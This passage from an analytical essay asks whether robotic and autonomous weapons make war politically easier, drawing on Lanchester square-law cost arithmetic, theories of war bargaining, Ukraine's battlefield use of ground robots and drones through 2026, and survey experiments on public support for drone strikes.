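It follows that *q*ₓ*x*² − *q*ᵧ*y*² stays the same throughout the battle. If this difference is positive at the start, *x* has aircraft left when *y* has none. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its number of aircraft. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

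ScienceBlog gives an example from the RAND report in which 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, face 950 of those drones. The table scores the two forces by the square law and by a simpler linear rule, under which strength is quality multiplied by number.

| Force | Quality | Square-law strength | Linear strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 superb fighters | 9 | 810,000 | 2,700 |
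| 950 cheap drones | 1 | 902,500 | 950 |

Under the square law, the drones win with about 304 survivors (the square root of the difference between the two scores), losing about 646 aircraft to destroy 300. Few governments would accept a victory with those losses if every aircraft carried a pilot. Because drones have no crews, commanders can plan for such losses, which supports the claim that machines make force politically easier to use.

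The example also makes it harder to argue that machine wars must be expensive. The RAND researchers chose the nine-to-one ratio because the German Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945, and they suggest it is about the largest lead to expect over a capable rival. In the past, the side that relied on numbers had to spend more in total to overcome such a lead. But a drone needs no ejection seat, life support or trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years. The researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American Valkyrie would. At that price, 950 drones cost as much as about 202 J-20s. If the superb fighters cost as much as J-20s, the winning drones cost a third less in total than the fighters they defeat.

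The saving may not last, because the loser can copy the winner. For the price of 300 J-20s, it could buy 1,410 drones of its own, with a square-law strength of almost two million, and its rival would have to match them. Two determined rivals could end up spending as much as before on more aircraft, so cheap drones make a war cheaper only against an enemy who cannot keep up.

Real air battles have not followed the square law closely. Massing aircraft did not bring the advantage the law predicts in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war or Korea, probably in part because pilots could not all find and fire at the enemy at once, as the law assumes. Under the linear rule, the 300 fighters win easily, and the other side would need more than 2,700 drones to beat them, which would cost as much as about 574 J-20s. A networked swarm might come closer to meeting Lanchester's assumption than pilots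 did in 1940. The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, an Australian introduction to the square law, ranks numbers ahead of technical quality in any future air campaign, but that ranking depends on the law holding.

Even an expensive machine war could do a government little political harm. The government can borrow the money and repay it over thirty years, but it has no similar way to defer the deaths of soldiers. If voters punish casualties much more than spending, the high price of robots will restrain a government only when money runs short.

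RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted to its graduate school in 2023, is less reassuring than the institute's article. It models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, in which autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic costs and increasing the political benefits of fighting. The author stresses that none of these effects is guaranteed and calls each incentive marginal. The study also found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention, which is evidence for the sceptics on the second link.

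### A war that hurts nobody settles nothing

Gartzke starts from why states fight. They use violence to take things or to make others give way, but most of the time they bargain instead. Like Fearon, he blames many wars on what rivals don't know about each other, and he adds that a war ends once they have learned enough from fighting to agree. So he asks what two states would learn from a war between machines.

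He compares it with an episode of the original *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation instead of bombing each other. Citizens whom the computer lists as dead report to "disintegration booths", where they really are killed. Such a war would show how much each planet was willing to suffer but nothing about its actual weapons, whereas a battle between robot armies would show whose machines were better but very little about either side's willingness to suffer.

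If one of the robot armies is destroyed, its owner can accept defeat, and may do so if the dispute is minor, or it can refuse and build more robots. In 1991, bombing wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him leave Kuwait. If the loser refuses, the winner can attack the robot factories, and if that fails, it can apply more pressure only by hurting people. The loser also has an incentive to hurt people, because it knows that its enemy bought machines out of dread of casualties and has no soldiers on the battlefield to kill.

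When only one side has machines, the other has an incentive to attack civilians from the start. Gartzke cites Somalia in 1993, where the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid persuaded President Clinton to withdraw by killing 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu. Gartzke's reasoning implies that if the soldiers had been robots, Aidid would have had to target American civilians or the citizens of an ally. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect weaker states to turn to terrorism, but Gartzke predicts that evenly matched states will face pressure to attack civilians too.

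Robot armies could settle a dispute the way a tournament does only if both governments accepted the result, and two governments that could agree to that could probably have reached a settlement without the battle. A battle between machines might decide a dispute over fishing rights, but not one over a country's independence.

The fear that governments safe from casualties will fight whenever they like is also only partly right. Gartzke does expect more frequent fighting, with rivals clashing almost continuously at a low level. He expects one side to back down in most clashes, but some to escalate. However, if the enemy's best response is to kill civilians, replacing soldiers with machines reduces the political pressure against fighting only at the start of a war, and that pressure returns later. The danger is greatest when a government does not foresee this, or when its enemy cannot reach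 its people.

Gartzke is not entirely consistent about how much fighting to expect. He says that conflict will become more frequent, but also that automation should mainly "relocate contests". Weak states unwilling to attack civilians would give in without a fight, while strong states would use force in places that were not previously worth a soldier's life. Total conflict would rise only if the new fights outnumbered those avoided, and Gartzke estimates neither in his article, which consists of theory and historical examples.

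Gartzke bases his prediction about civilians largely on the Second World War. Britain and the United States built heavy bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches. They planned to bomb military targets, but switched to cities when their crews could not hit those targets reliably. This shows that a plan to save lives with technology can end in killing civilians on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence that killing civilians ends wars. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with Japan's surrender, but historians still dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed, and Germany fought on through years of bombing until enemy armies occupied it. Leaders may still attack civilians if they believe it will work. Between two nuclear powers, attacking cities could be suicidal, so fighting between their machines might continue without a result.

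Gartzke also considers how machines could spare civilians. In the First World War, Britain and Germany mostly kept their battle fleets in port because neither dared risk losing them. A country whose survival depended on its robot army might be equally reluctant to use it. It would then have to send soldiers again or not fight at all.

Gartzke's argument conflicts with the claim that machine wars are expensive. He accepts that losing machines shows a state's resolve if they cost a lot compared with what is at stake. A state that lost half its national income in drones and kept fighting would leave no doubt about its determination. A war between ruinously expensive robot armies could therefore settle a dispute without anyone attacking civilians. Gartzke's warning applies in full if the armies turn out to be cheap.

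### Politics drives escalation and technology mediates it

In *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used Cold War evidence to examine whether new weapons cause wars to escalate. She concluded that technology is usually an intervening factor. Political aims and strategy push states towards escalation, and the available weapons affect whether and how they escalate. States also choose which weapons to develop, so a dangerous arsenal may result from an aggressive strategy rather than cause it.

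China's entry into the Korean War fits her view. Beijing objected to a hostile army approaching its border, and it would have objected about as strongly to an army of robots. The same reasoning casts doubt on forecasts that add robots to today's conflicts and keep everything else fixed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) criticises such forecasts for imagining "the weapons of tomorrow in the wars of today", when the political context of war may also change.

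In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a huge AI-driven lead in conventional arms would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. He is writing about AI far more capable than a drone's targeting software, so the point should hold more strongly for autonomous weapons. Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly feared its rival was about to become safe from nuclear retaliation might attack first.

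Talmadge's view weakens the fourth link but does not break it. A factor that only mediates can still decide the outcome, as a loaded gun in the house can during a family quarrel. In the Taiwan scenario from the previous section, the motive for the clash is political, but the clash might not happen if the Americans had only crewed ships to send.

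## How far machines have replaced soldiers

The claim that machines make war easier depends first on machines replacing soldiers, and the war in Ukraine is the best test of whether they do. Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and by 2026 both armies were using uncrewed systems every day. But a remotely operated robot can replace a soldier as well as an autonomous one can, so the number of dangerous jobs machines do is poor evidence of how much machine learning they use.

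### Supply

Machines have replaced soldiers most thoroughly in supply. Ordinary vehicles can no longer bring supplies to the front line or take the wounded back because so many FPV ("first-person view") drones attack near it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). An FPV drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using video from its camera. Ukraine has invested heavily in ground robots to replace the vehicles, and almost every brigade now has a unit of them. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads robotic systems in the Da Vinci Wolves regiment, says one robot can carry more than about ten soldiers can.

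President Zelensky put the number of ground-robot missions in the first three months of 2026 at more than 22,000, a figure widely repeated, for example in The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*. The defence ministry later released monthly figures, which the news channel 24 Канал published in *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026). These add up to 24,543 missions for the same three months, and the monthly total rose every month after that, reaching 31,398 in October. The vast majority of these missions were simple supply runs.

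Soldiers have a reason to report high numbers, because their unit earns points toward new equipment for each successful mission it logs in Delta, the army's battlefield software. Failed runs earn nothing and don't appear in the total. A unit might also split one load between two carts, and some of the growth may come from units that were slow to start logging. Still, bookkeeping alone can't easily explain the fourfold rise in the total between January and October.

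The ministry's figures leave out the supply runs that soldiers still make on foot, so they can't be used to work out the robots' share of supply. The only estimates of that share come from officers. Lieutenant Colonel Maksym Zhorin, then deputy commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said in 24 Канал's *Ворог за нами не встигає* that machines do about 90% of his corps's supply without soldiers, counting flying drones as well as ground robots. Oleksandr Syrskyi, a former commander-in-chief, estimated 60% or more for supply and medical evacuation together, according to Позняковська (2026), in *РФ випробовує твариноподібних роботів*. Both could be right, since Zhorin's corps is a leader in using ground robots.

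Robots can handle much of the supply partly because so few soldiers remain at the front. October's total comes to about 1,000 missions a day, which is less than one for each kilometre of the active front, which Syrskyi puts at 1,250 kilometres. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported in February that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. At the October average, such a sector would get between four and eight missions a day, which could well deliver most of what a dozen people need.

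The Khartia unit's ground robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, because of FPV drones and mines, according to an officer quoted in Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026). At that loss rate, October's missions along the whole front would have used up about 8,000 to 10,000 robots. Ukraine's entire fleet numbers several thousand, so losses near Kupiansk are probably much higher than average, though other sectors may be heading toward the same loss rate. Zelensky has told industry to deliver at least 50,000 ground robots, according to ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026). At October's pace and Kupiansk's loss rate, 50,000 would last five or six months, which lends some support to the argument that robot forces are costly.

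### Evacuation

Evacuation is harder than supply because the robot has to reach a wounded person, who may be unable to move, and bring them back alive. One Ukrainian battalion reported that its robots failed to reach the positions in four out of five attempts to fetch wounded soldiers. The Week, citing the technology site Ars Technica, doesn't say how many attempts there were, so the figure could be based on a dozen cases in one bad sector or on hundreds.

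If the figure is typical, it is a serious failure. If each attempt had a one in five chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one robot would arrive in three attempts would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The real chance would be lower, because the minefield or drone crew that stopped one robot is still there for the next. Soldiers can usually survive a late delivery of water, but a bleeding soldier may not live until the third attempt.

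The battalion's experience cannot be checked against the official totals, because they include only successes, or against Syrskyi's estimate, because it combines evacuation with supply. If 95% of the jobs were supply runs, and machines did 62% of those but only 20% of evacuations, the combined share would still be about 60%.

Robots have managed some rescues that a stretcher party could hardly have attempted. Ukrainian military intelligence used one to bring a soldier out of a Russian-held settlement, according to Главред's *Третину піхоти можуть вивести з фронту* (2026). An operator from the 13th Brigade said that losing two or three soldiers in a rescue attempt harms a unit's morale and strength much more than losing a robot. When the robot fails, though, either somebody goes in person or the wounded soldier waits.

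### Holding positions

A ground robot called the Droid TW 12.7, armed with a heavy machine gun, held off Russian attacks on one forward position for almost six weeks. No infantry were permanently stationed there, but Главред's wording doesn't rule out visits, and someone presumably had to bring ammunition. The robot is a good example of a remotely operated weapon replacing soldiers, although Главред describes it as in effect an "autonomous" firing post one sentence after calling it fully remote-controlled.

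Zhorin thinks it is impossible at present to hold positions or advance without people. He explains that a single soldier can hide in a burrow, climb a tree or run elsewhere as needed, whereas robots need a separate machine for each function. Syrskyi says technology that can fully replace infantry exists mainly in concepts and promotional demonstrations, according to UA.News' *Syrsky explained why drones still cannot replace infantry on the front lines*. Neither man has an obvious reason to understate what robots can do, and Zhorin has spent much of the year promoting them.

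It is also unclear whom the machines are replacing. Livingstone found front-line units at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, with some at 30%, and cites an estimated shortfall of 300,000 people across the Ukrainian army. She concludes that Ukraine is in many cases replacing infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery, but many of those infantry positions were already vacant. Where Ukraine had no soldier to send, the alternative to a machine was an empty trench and probably a retreat. Using a machine there helps Ukraine hold ground and keep fighting, but it doesn't take a soldier out of danger.

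Ukraine turned to robots because it was running out of people in a war it could not avoid. The political argument concerns governments that could have sent soldiers, so Ukraine's experience is good evidence of what the machines can do but weak evidence of how a government that could choose whether to fight would behave.

### Assaults

North of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, five Russian soldiers slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. Operators attacked them with three flying drones and two ground robots carrying large-calibre machine guns, and killed all five. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) stresses that no Ukrainian troops had to come near. The attack was robot-only in the sense that no attacker was exposed, but people controlled all five machines. The target was also an isolated squad without support, which is far easier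 to destroy than a fortified line.

Other robot assaults had similarly limited aims. In May 2026 Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade used three robots against a Russian shelter. One distracted the defenders while another brought up 300 kilograms of explosives, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. In an attack filmed in the summer of 2025, one robot drove into a Russian strongpoint and blew itself up while others waited nearby, and several Russians surrendered.

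The largest documented use of machines in place of soldiers came in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive by the Third Army Corps near the town of Lyman. The corps revealed the operation in mid-September 2026 and declared it finished on 14 October, claiming to have retaken 277 square kilometres. Robots fired pairs of grenade launchers at Russian positions, then drove in and exploded. Heavy drones carried other robots over the front and set them down behind the Russians. According to Zhorin, several operators sat in one room, each with a different type of drone. Some drones scouted, some attacked and some protected the ground robots.

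Zhorin also gives much of the credit to well-trained infantry, and Aleksei Ramm, a Russian reserve major, agrees that robots need them. Ramm told the Russian state outlet Украина.ру, in *Роботы не заменят пехоту* (2026), that Ukraine had tried 30 or 40 robot attacks during Vivaldi. He asked how a "cart" could hold a position after driving onto it, and said that nothing happens until assault troops arrive. Ramm wants to belittle Ukraine's robots and Zhorin wants to advertise them, so their agreement that infantry must take and hold the ground is more credible than either man's claim alone. Reuters journalists who visited the corps's robot company for The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* also found that the machines struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can.

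Ukraine reported 203 clashes along the front on one day in mid-October and 115 on one day at the start of December. Even if Ramm's count was several times too low, robots carried out only a small percentage of the attacks in those weeks.

A bigger robot assault may have followed. Russian channels published footage of 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking near Lyman, apparently on 28 October. They counted 18 with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives, and claimed that Russian drones had stopped the attack. If the Russian account is right, this was the largest robot assault on record. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) found no Ukrainian confirmation by 6 November, and no evidence that settled how many robots took part or whether infantry supported them. 24 Канал nevertheless treats the Russian account as established and calls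 the attack a historic first.

### The forecast that robots would replace 30% of infantry

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commanded the Third Army Corps until the autumn, argued that robots could allow as much as 30% of the infantry to leave the front line by the end of the year if Ukraine kept innovating (Dagens, 2026). He thought the share could later reach 80%, leaving a small elite infantry for jobs that machines cannot do.

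The forecast then became a target for his own corps, though the stated deadline varied. In late May an adviser said it was the end of 2026, according to online.ua's *The Third Army Corps plans to replace part of the NRK infantry*. In June Zhorin put it in the autumn, according to 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026). In September Reuters reported that the corps was aiming for the end of the year.

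During Vivaldi, the Ukrainian outlet Новини.LIVE claimed in the headline and opening of *Третій армійський корпус на 30% зменшив присутність людей на нулі* that robots had already allowed the Third Army Corps to cut its front-line infantry by 30%. Zhorin's quotations later in the article do not confirm this. He says that robots might take over some 70% of an infantryman's tasks in the future, and he doubts that they can ever take over everything. In his interview with 24 Канал, he hoped that robots would take over half of all tasks by the end of the year "at best". At the end of November he was still telling interviewers that a robot cannot replace a soldier as such but can take over certain functions, according to Укрінформ's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси можуть перебирати на себе дедалі більше функцій піхоти*.

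So the corps may have met the target, but no independent count supports that, and the target covered one well-equipped corps, not the whole Ukrainian army. Censor.NET's *Dmytro Rohoziuk becomes new commander of Third Army Corps, says Biletskyi* reports that Biletskyi now commands a larger grouping of three corps, which holds 26% of the front. If his methods work, the results should appear next in that grouping.

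Some of the confusion comes from treating a share of tasks as a share of soldiers. Suppose four soldiers hold a position and spend half their working time fetching supplies. If robots take over the fetching, machines do 50% of the tasks, but the position still needs four people to keep watch and fight, so the number of soldiers in danger has not changed. The soldiers spend less time in the open, which is a real gain, though a smaller one than a reader might assume from the 50% figure. Dagens switches between the two measures within a few lines, first describing a plan for robots to do 30% of infantry tasks and then quoting Biletskyi on 30% of infantrymen.

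The starting point for measuring replacement is uncertain too. Even the Third Army Corps has brigades below full strength. A company that should have 100 soldiers but has 70 is already 30% smaller before robots replace anyone. Biletskyi told Reuters that infantry now perform 10% of the tasks they did before drones became widespread. Machines have taken over some of the other 90%, but some of those tasks have surely stopped, because soldiers can't patrol or move in daylight where drones attack anything that moves.

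### Air strikes

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a military branch devoted to drones, claimed 20,025 Russian casualties in November 2026, including 7,354 dead. That is 29% of the 68,104 casualties Ukraine claimed to have inflicted that month, according to UA.News' *New Record* (2026). In September the branch had claimed 13,468 casualties.

The true share for drones is probably higher than 29%, because most ordinary brigades also fly drones and the branch's figure presumably excludes their strikes. But both numbers come from a country at war counting its enemy's losses. Drone crews film their attacks, which makes the deaths easier to check than those from artillery. The footage can't reliably show who was wounded, though, and nearly two thirds of the claimed casualties are wounded.

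A drone pilot working behind the trenches is also safer than the rifleman or mortar crew who might have done the same job, but each side hunts the other's pilots there. Zhorin says that during Vivaldi his corps destroyed Russian launch sites and control posts, and even took drone operators prisoner as it advanced.

Machines have spared some of the people who use them, but casualties among their targets have risen, and the war has not become less deadly overall. By Ukraine's count, Russia had lost 449,404 soldiers, killed and wounded, by the start of December, more than in any earlier full year of the war.

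### Why jamming favours autonomy

Ukraine's ground robots depend almost entirely on operators. In the robot company that Reuters visited, operators work from a command centre, using screens and controllers like those of a games console. Machine learning may help with steering or improve the picture, but people find the targets and fire. Noone reports that autonomy has gone further in flying drones on both sides, mainly because of jamming.

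A jammer drowns the pilot's radio signal in noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a drone gets harder to control as it flies away from its pilot and towards a jammer near the target. If the drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and one kilometre from a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the noise arrives a hundred times as strong as the commands. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives. The link therefore tends to fail in the last stretch of flight, when the pilot most needs to control the drone.

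Armies can counter jamming with a more resilient link. Starlink, the American satellite internet service, has kept Ukrainian ground robots connected for longer than ordinary radio could, because it switches rapidly between frequencies. A drone can also trail an optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot disrupt. Alternatively, software can finish the attack on a target that the pilot has already chosen. This is the more limited of the two kinds of "last mile" autonomy that Wood and colleagues distinguish.

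A drone pilot has usually seen the target by the time the drone is 500 metres away, but if jamming cuts the link twenty kilometres out, the drone can only fly to coordinates set before launch or search for something to attack. Better jamming therefore pushes designers towards weapons that choose their own targets, even if no general wants to give up control.

Ground robots also need autonomy to cope with lost signals, but it is harder to achieve for them than for drones. Hills and vegetation also interfere more with their signals. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects the Ukrainians to work hard on autonomous driving and probably to solve the problem at scale. But even the latest machine vision has trouble with the churned-up ground between the armies. A ground robot that loses its link can stop and wait, unlike a drone in flight,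 but it won't survive long standing still in the open. Tollast adds that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block Starlink. If they succeed, Ukraine's ground robots could become much less useful until their software improves.

### The Hornet strikes

In June 2026 Ukraine reportedly used drones called Hornets against targets around Mariupol, on the Russian supply route to occupied Crimea. In *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Cory Alpert described them as fully AI-powered drones that lock on to targets and strike "all without human intervention". If this is literally true, Ukraine has used autonomous weapons in a sustained campaign, and the common view of drones as weapons flown by remote pilots is out of date.

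Alpert cites no operator, manufacturer or official for his claim that the Hornets strike without human intervention, and the description fits two different kinds of weapon. One flies itself to a target that a person has already chosen, such as a bridge picked the day before, as a cruise missile does. The other patrols a road and picks out a target, such as a lorry, that nobody had chosen when it took off. The column doesn't say what the Hornets hit or when those targets were chosen, so it doesn't establish which kind they are.

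Alpert's other examples also call for caution. He writes that a United Nations panel found that a Turkish drone had attacked retreating fighters without a human decision. The panel, which reported on Libya in 2021, described a weapon programmed to be able to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that the weapon had selected a human target in that mode. Alpert also blames "autonomous systems" for the deadly 40-kilometre-wide belt between the two armies, although human pilots fly the FPV drones that do much of the killing there.

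The people who operate the machines give a different account, in which humans still control them. Ukrainian crews have let journalists watch them steer robots and fire their weapons. Zhorin expects that soldiers will have to keep controlling the robots directly, whatever the software can do. Wood and colleagues found Ukrainian firms selling modules that take over only after a pilot has picked the target. They have an interest in saying so, since a government that depends on Western aid would rather not announce that its machines decide whom to kill. Most of their testimony also concerns ground robots and short-range drones, not Hornets deep behind the front, where a control link is hardest to keep.

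Most likely, people chose the Hornets' targets, or at least narrow areas and types of target, and software did the rest of the flying. But the pressure towards autonomy is greatest for weapons like the Hornet, and a drone sent to hunt lorries far beyond radio range would have had to choose among them itself. One column is not enough evidence that this happened, but it would be rash to rule it out.

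### Russia's machines

Russia began using armed ground robots early. In March 2024, its troops near Avdiivka supported an assault with tracked robots carrying automatic grenade launchers, and it has since introduced newer models such as the Kurier and the Impuls. But there is no confirmed case of Russia attacking with dozens of ground robots at once, according to Фокус's *Без единого пехотинца*. Zhorin says Russia can't keep up in ground robots, though it has matched or outnumbered Ukraine in flying drones in some sectors. Starlink cut off the Russian military's access to its terminals in February 2026, which must have widened the gap.

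Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026. But Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally of Russian ground robots lost since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November. The two figures can't both be counts of destroyed machines, but some robots may have survived being hit, and different offices may count differently. Either figure implies that Russia has thousands of ground robots, which seem to be mostly for supply.

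Ukrainian officials also say these losses force Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. If they are right, an army that relies on machines for a dangerous job may have to return soldiers to it when the machines run out. By then, it may have lost the trucks, drivers and habits that once made the job less dangerous.

Russia's casualties also suggest that it has replaced fewer soldiers than Ukraine has. Ukraine's claim for November averages about 2,270 Russian casualties a day. Even if the real number is half that, Russia is still attacking mainly with people.

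### American and Chinese programmes

The United States has delivered far fewer autonomous weapons than it promised. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, chiefly to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on it over two years. By the August 2025 deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, according to press accounts. The work then went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body under US Special Operations Command.

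Funding for autonomy has grown faster than deliveries. In its request for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own budget line for the first time, at $13.4 billion. That was a little over 1% of the roughly $1 trillion total, but far more than Replicator ever had. For the following year, the White House has proposed $1.5 trillion for defence as a whole. In June 2026 the Air Force began to buy its next autonomous aircraft separately from their software, with firms such as General Atomics and Lockheed Martin building the aircraft and Shield AI and Anduril writing the software. Alpert thinks this should speed things up, but he notes that the Pentagon has yet to connect awarding contracts with getting machines onto a battlefield.

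Some products have arrived quickly. Anduril took less than two years to get from a sketch to production of Roadrunner, an interceptor that can make decisions from its own sensor data. Its Australian branch took three years to get the underwater drone Ghost Shark from concept to deployment. Neither replaces many soldiers, because an interceptor does the work of an anti-aircraft missile and an underwater drone takes on patrols that would otherwise need a submarine and its crew. The American programmes concentrate on aircraft and vessels, where machines can replace expensive crews. Ukraine's robots mostly keep infantry out of danger, and infantry suffer most of the deaths in a land war. A president who wanted to occupy a country without casualties would need robots like Ukraine's, but with abilities they do not yet have.

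China is harder to assess. It published a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan ($250 billion) for 2025 but no figure for autonomous weapons, and outside estimates of its actual defence spending are higher. At a joint exercise with Cambodia in 2024, its soldiers displayed robot dogs with rifles on their backs. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged ground robots. The parade showed that the machines exist, but not how many there are or how well they work, and it revealed little about their software. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no battlefield record to compare with Ukraine's or Russia's.

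### The evidence by task

The table covers Ukraine's forces up to November 2026.

| Task | Share done by machines | Degree of autonomy | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | About 90% in the Third Army Corps (Zhorin); 60% or more with evacuation included (Syrskyi) | Low: operators steer the robots | Fair. The ministry counts successful missions every month, but the shares are officers' estimates |
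| Evacuation | Unknown; one battalion's robots failed in four out of five attempts | Low: operators steer the robots | Poor. One second-hand report, and official totals that leave out failures |
| Holding positions | Small; robots hold single posts for weeks, and people still hold the line | Low: operators watch and fire | Fair. Few cases, but Zhorin and Syrskyi agree on the limits |
| Assault | Probably a small percentage of attacks | Low: several operators for each attack | Fair for Dobropillya and Vivaldi, poor for the 28 robots near Lyman |
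| Air strikes | Large; one branch alone claims 29% of Russian casualties in November | Mixed: pilots usually choose the target, and software finishes an unknown share of attacks | Poor. Ukrainian claims about casualties, and no count of strikes by degree of autonomy |

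## Whether governments use force more readily when no soldiers are at risk

The second step in the argument is that machines make it politically easier to use force. Whether they do depends on how voters, officers and governments behave when they have a choice about fighting, which Ukraine does not. Most of the evidence is about remotely operated drones, and much of it comes from surveys that ask Americans about hypothetical missions.

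### How casualties affect support for a war

In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller compared American polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold. Support therefore fell as much when casualties rose from 100 to 1,000 as when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000.

If that rule is right, replacing only some of its soldiers would gain a government very little support. Halving casualties would add about 4.5 points. Ukraine's Third Army Corps hoped to replace 30% of its infantry, and if that also cut casualties by 30%, it would add about 2.3 points. A government would have to prevent 90% of its casualties to gain 15 points. The rule can't be applied to a war with no casualties, because it depends on the logarithm of their number, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

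The rule may also attribute the effects of time to casualties. A running total of casualties can only rise, so anything else that wears down support during a long war, such as its expense, will look like a reaction to the casualties.

In *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler disagreed with Mueller about what matters most to voters, arguing that Americans will tolerate casualties if they expect the war to succeed. Walsh and Schulzke point out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) that support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. But they add that it is hard to show voters that a campaign against insurgents is working, because the enemy hides among civilians and seldom fights battles with a clear winner. Since voters in those wars saw many casualties but little evidence of success, it is hard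 to tell from the polls which of the two reduced their support.

Replacing soldiers with robots removes the main source of political opposition to war if voters object to the deaths themselves. But if voters treat deaths as a sign that the war is going badly, they might treat wrecked robots the same way. A government whose robots spent a year failing to take a town could then lose public support for the war even if none of its soldiers had died.

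### Surveys about drones

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed, so that a difference in the answers should come from that detail. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran one for a 2015 study, using a fictional news story about American military action in Yemen. More than 3,000 people read about a drone strike, an air strike by a piloted aircraft or an operation by ground troops, according to TruePublica's *Drones ‘lower threshold of lethal force’ academic study finds*. William Shelby's review, *Considerations for the Study of Combat-Capable Robots*, reports that people preferred drones to ground troops for interventions without strong public support. A later set of experiments, *Prone to Drone*, also found more support for force with drones than with ground troops and traced the difference to a belief that drones are less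 risky.

Walsh and Schulzke explain in their 2018 book why survey answers about drones are hard to interpret. A drone keeps its pilot out of danger, and it can also watch a target for hours and strike when fewer civilians are nearby. In the past, armed forces usually had to choose between protecting pilots and sparing civilians, because a pilot who flew high enough to avoid anti-aircraft fire was less likely to hit the right building. Someone who approves of a drone strike may therefore be thinking of the pilot, the civilians or both. In an experiment by Walsh that Shelby reviews, support for force rose when an attack avoided American casualties and fell when it killed more civilians.

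*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), the dissertation from which Erik Lin-Greenberg's work on shootdowns grew, contains the most detailed results. He told people that a hostile state had begun developing chemical weapons, and that the United States planned to destroy the factory with special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone. Two groups, one of military officers and one of the public, decided whether to launch the mission after being told that the U.S. force had a 50% chance of coming under attack and a moderate chance of success. A third, larger group only approved or disapproved of the plan, and for this group he varied the chance of success.

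| Who answered | Answer counted | Ground forces | Crewed bomber | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 military officers | Would launch | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| 303 members of the public | Would launch | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| 1,609 members of the public, success unlikely | Approve | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| 1,609 members of the public, success likely | Approve | 53% | 61% | 77% |

The last two rows come from a single group of 1,609 people, about half of whom read each version. Sending a drone instead of ground forces raised approval by about 24 points in both versions. Most of that gain came from taking the pilot out of the aircraft, since a crewed bomber was only five to eight points more popular than ground forces.

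A better chance of success raised approval by 37 to 41 points. 53% approved of a ground raid that would probably work, while 40% approved of a drone strike that would probably fail. Lin-Greenberg concludes that these results support Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, and that the effect of success "dwarfed" that of the choice of weapon. "Dwarfed" seems too strong, since using drones instead of a ground raid raised approval by at least 24 points, well over half of 37. The advantage of drones also didn't shrink when success was likely, as it should have if people stopped minding casualties once they expected to win.

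People who wanted the United States to play an active part in the world's conflicts supported ground forces and drones about equally. The extra support for drones must therefore have come mainly from people warier of intervention, which fits the Yemen study. A government has to win these people over for an unpopular war.

The 303 people in the smaller public sample were no more supportive of drones than of ground forces. With about 100 people in each group, chance could hide a modest effect, but probably not a gain of more than about ten points. Lin-Greenberg suspects that the question was the problem, because ordinary people never have to decide whether to launch a raid but often approve or disapprove of one. He may be right, but he wrote the second question after the first showed no effect.

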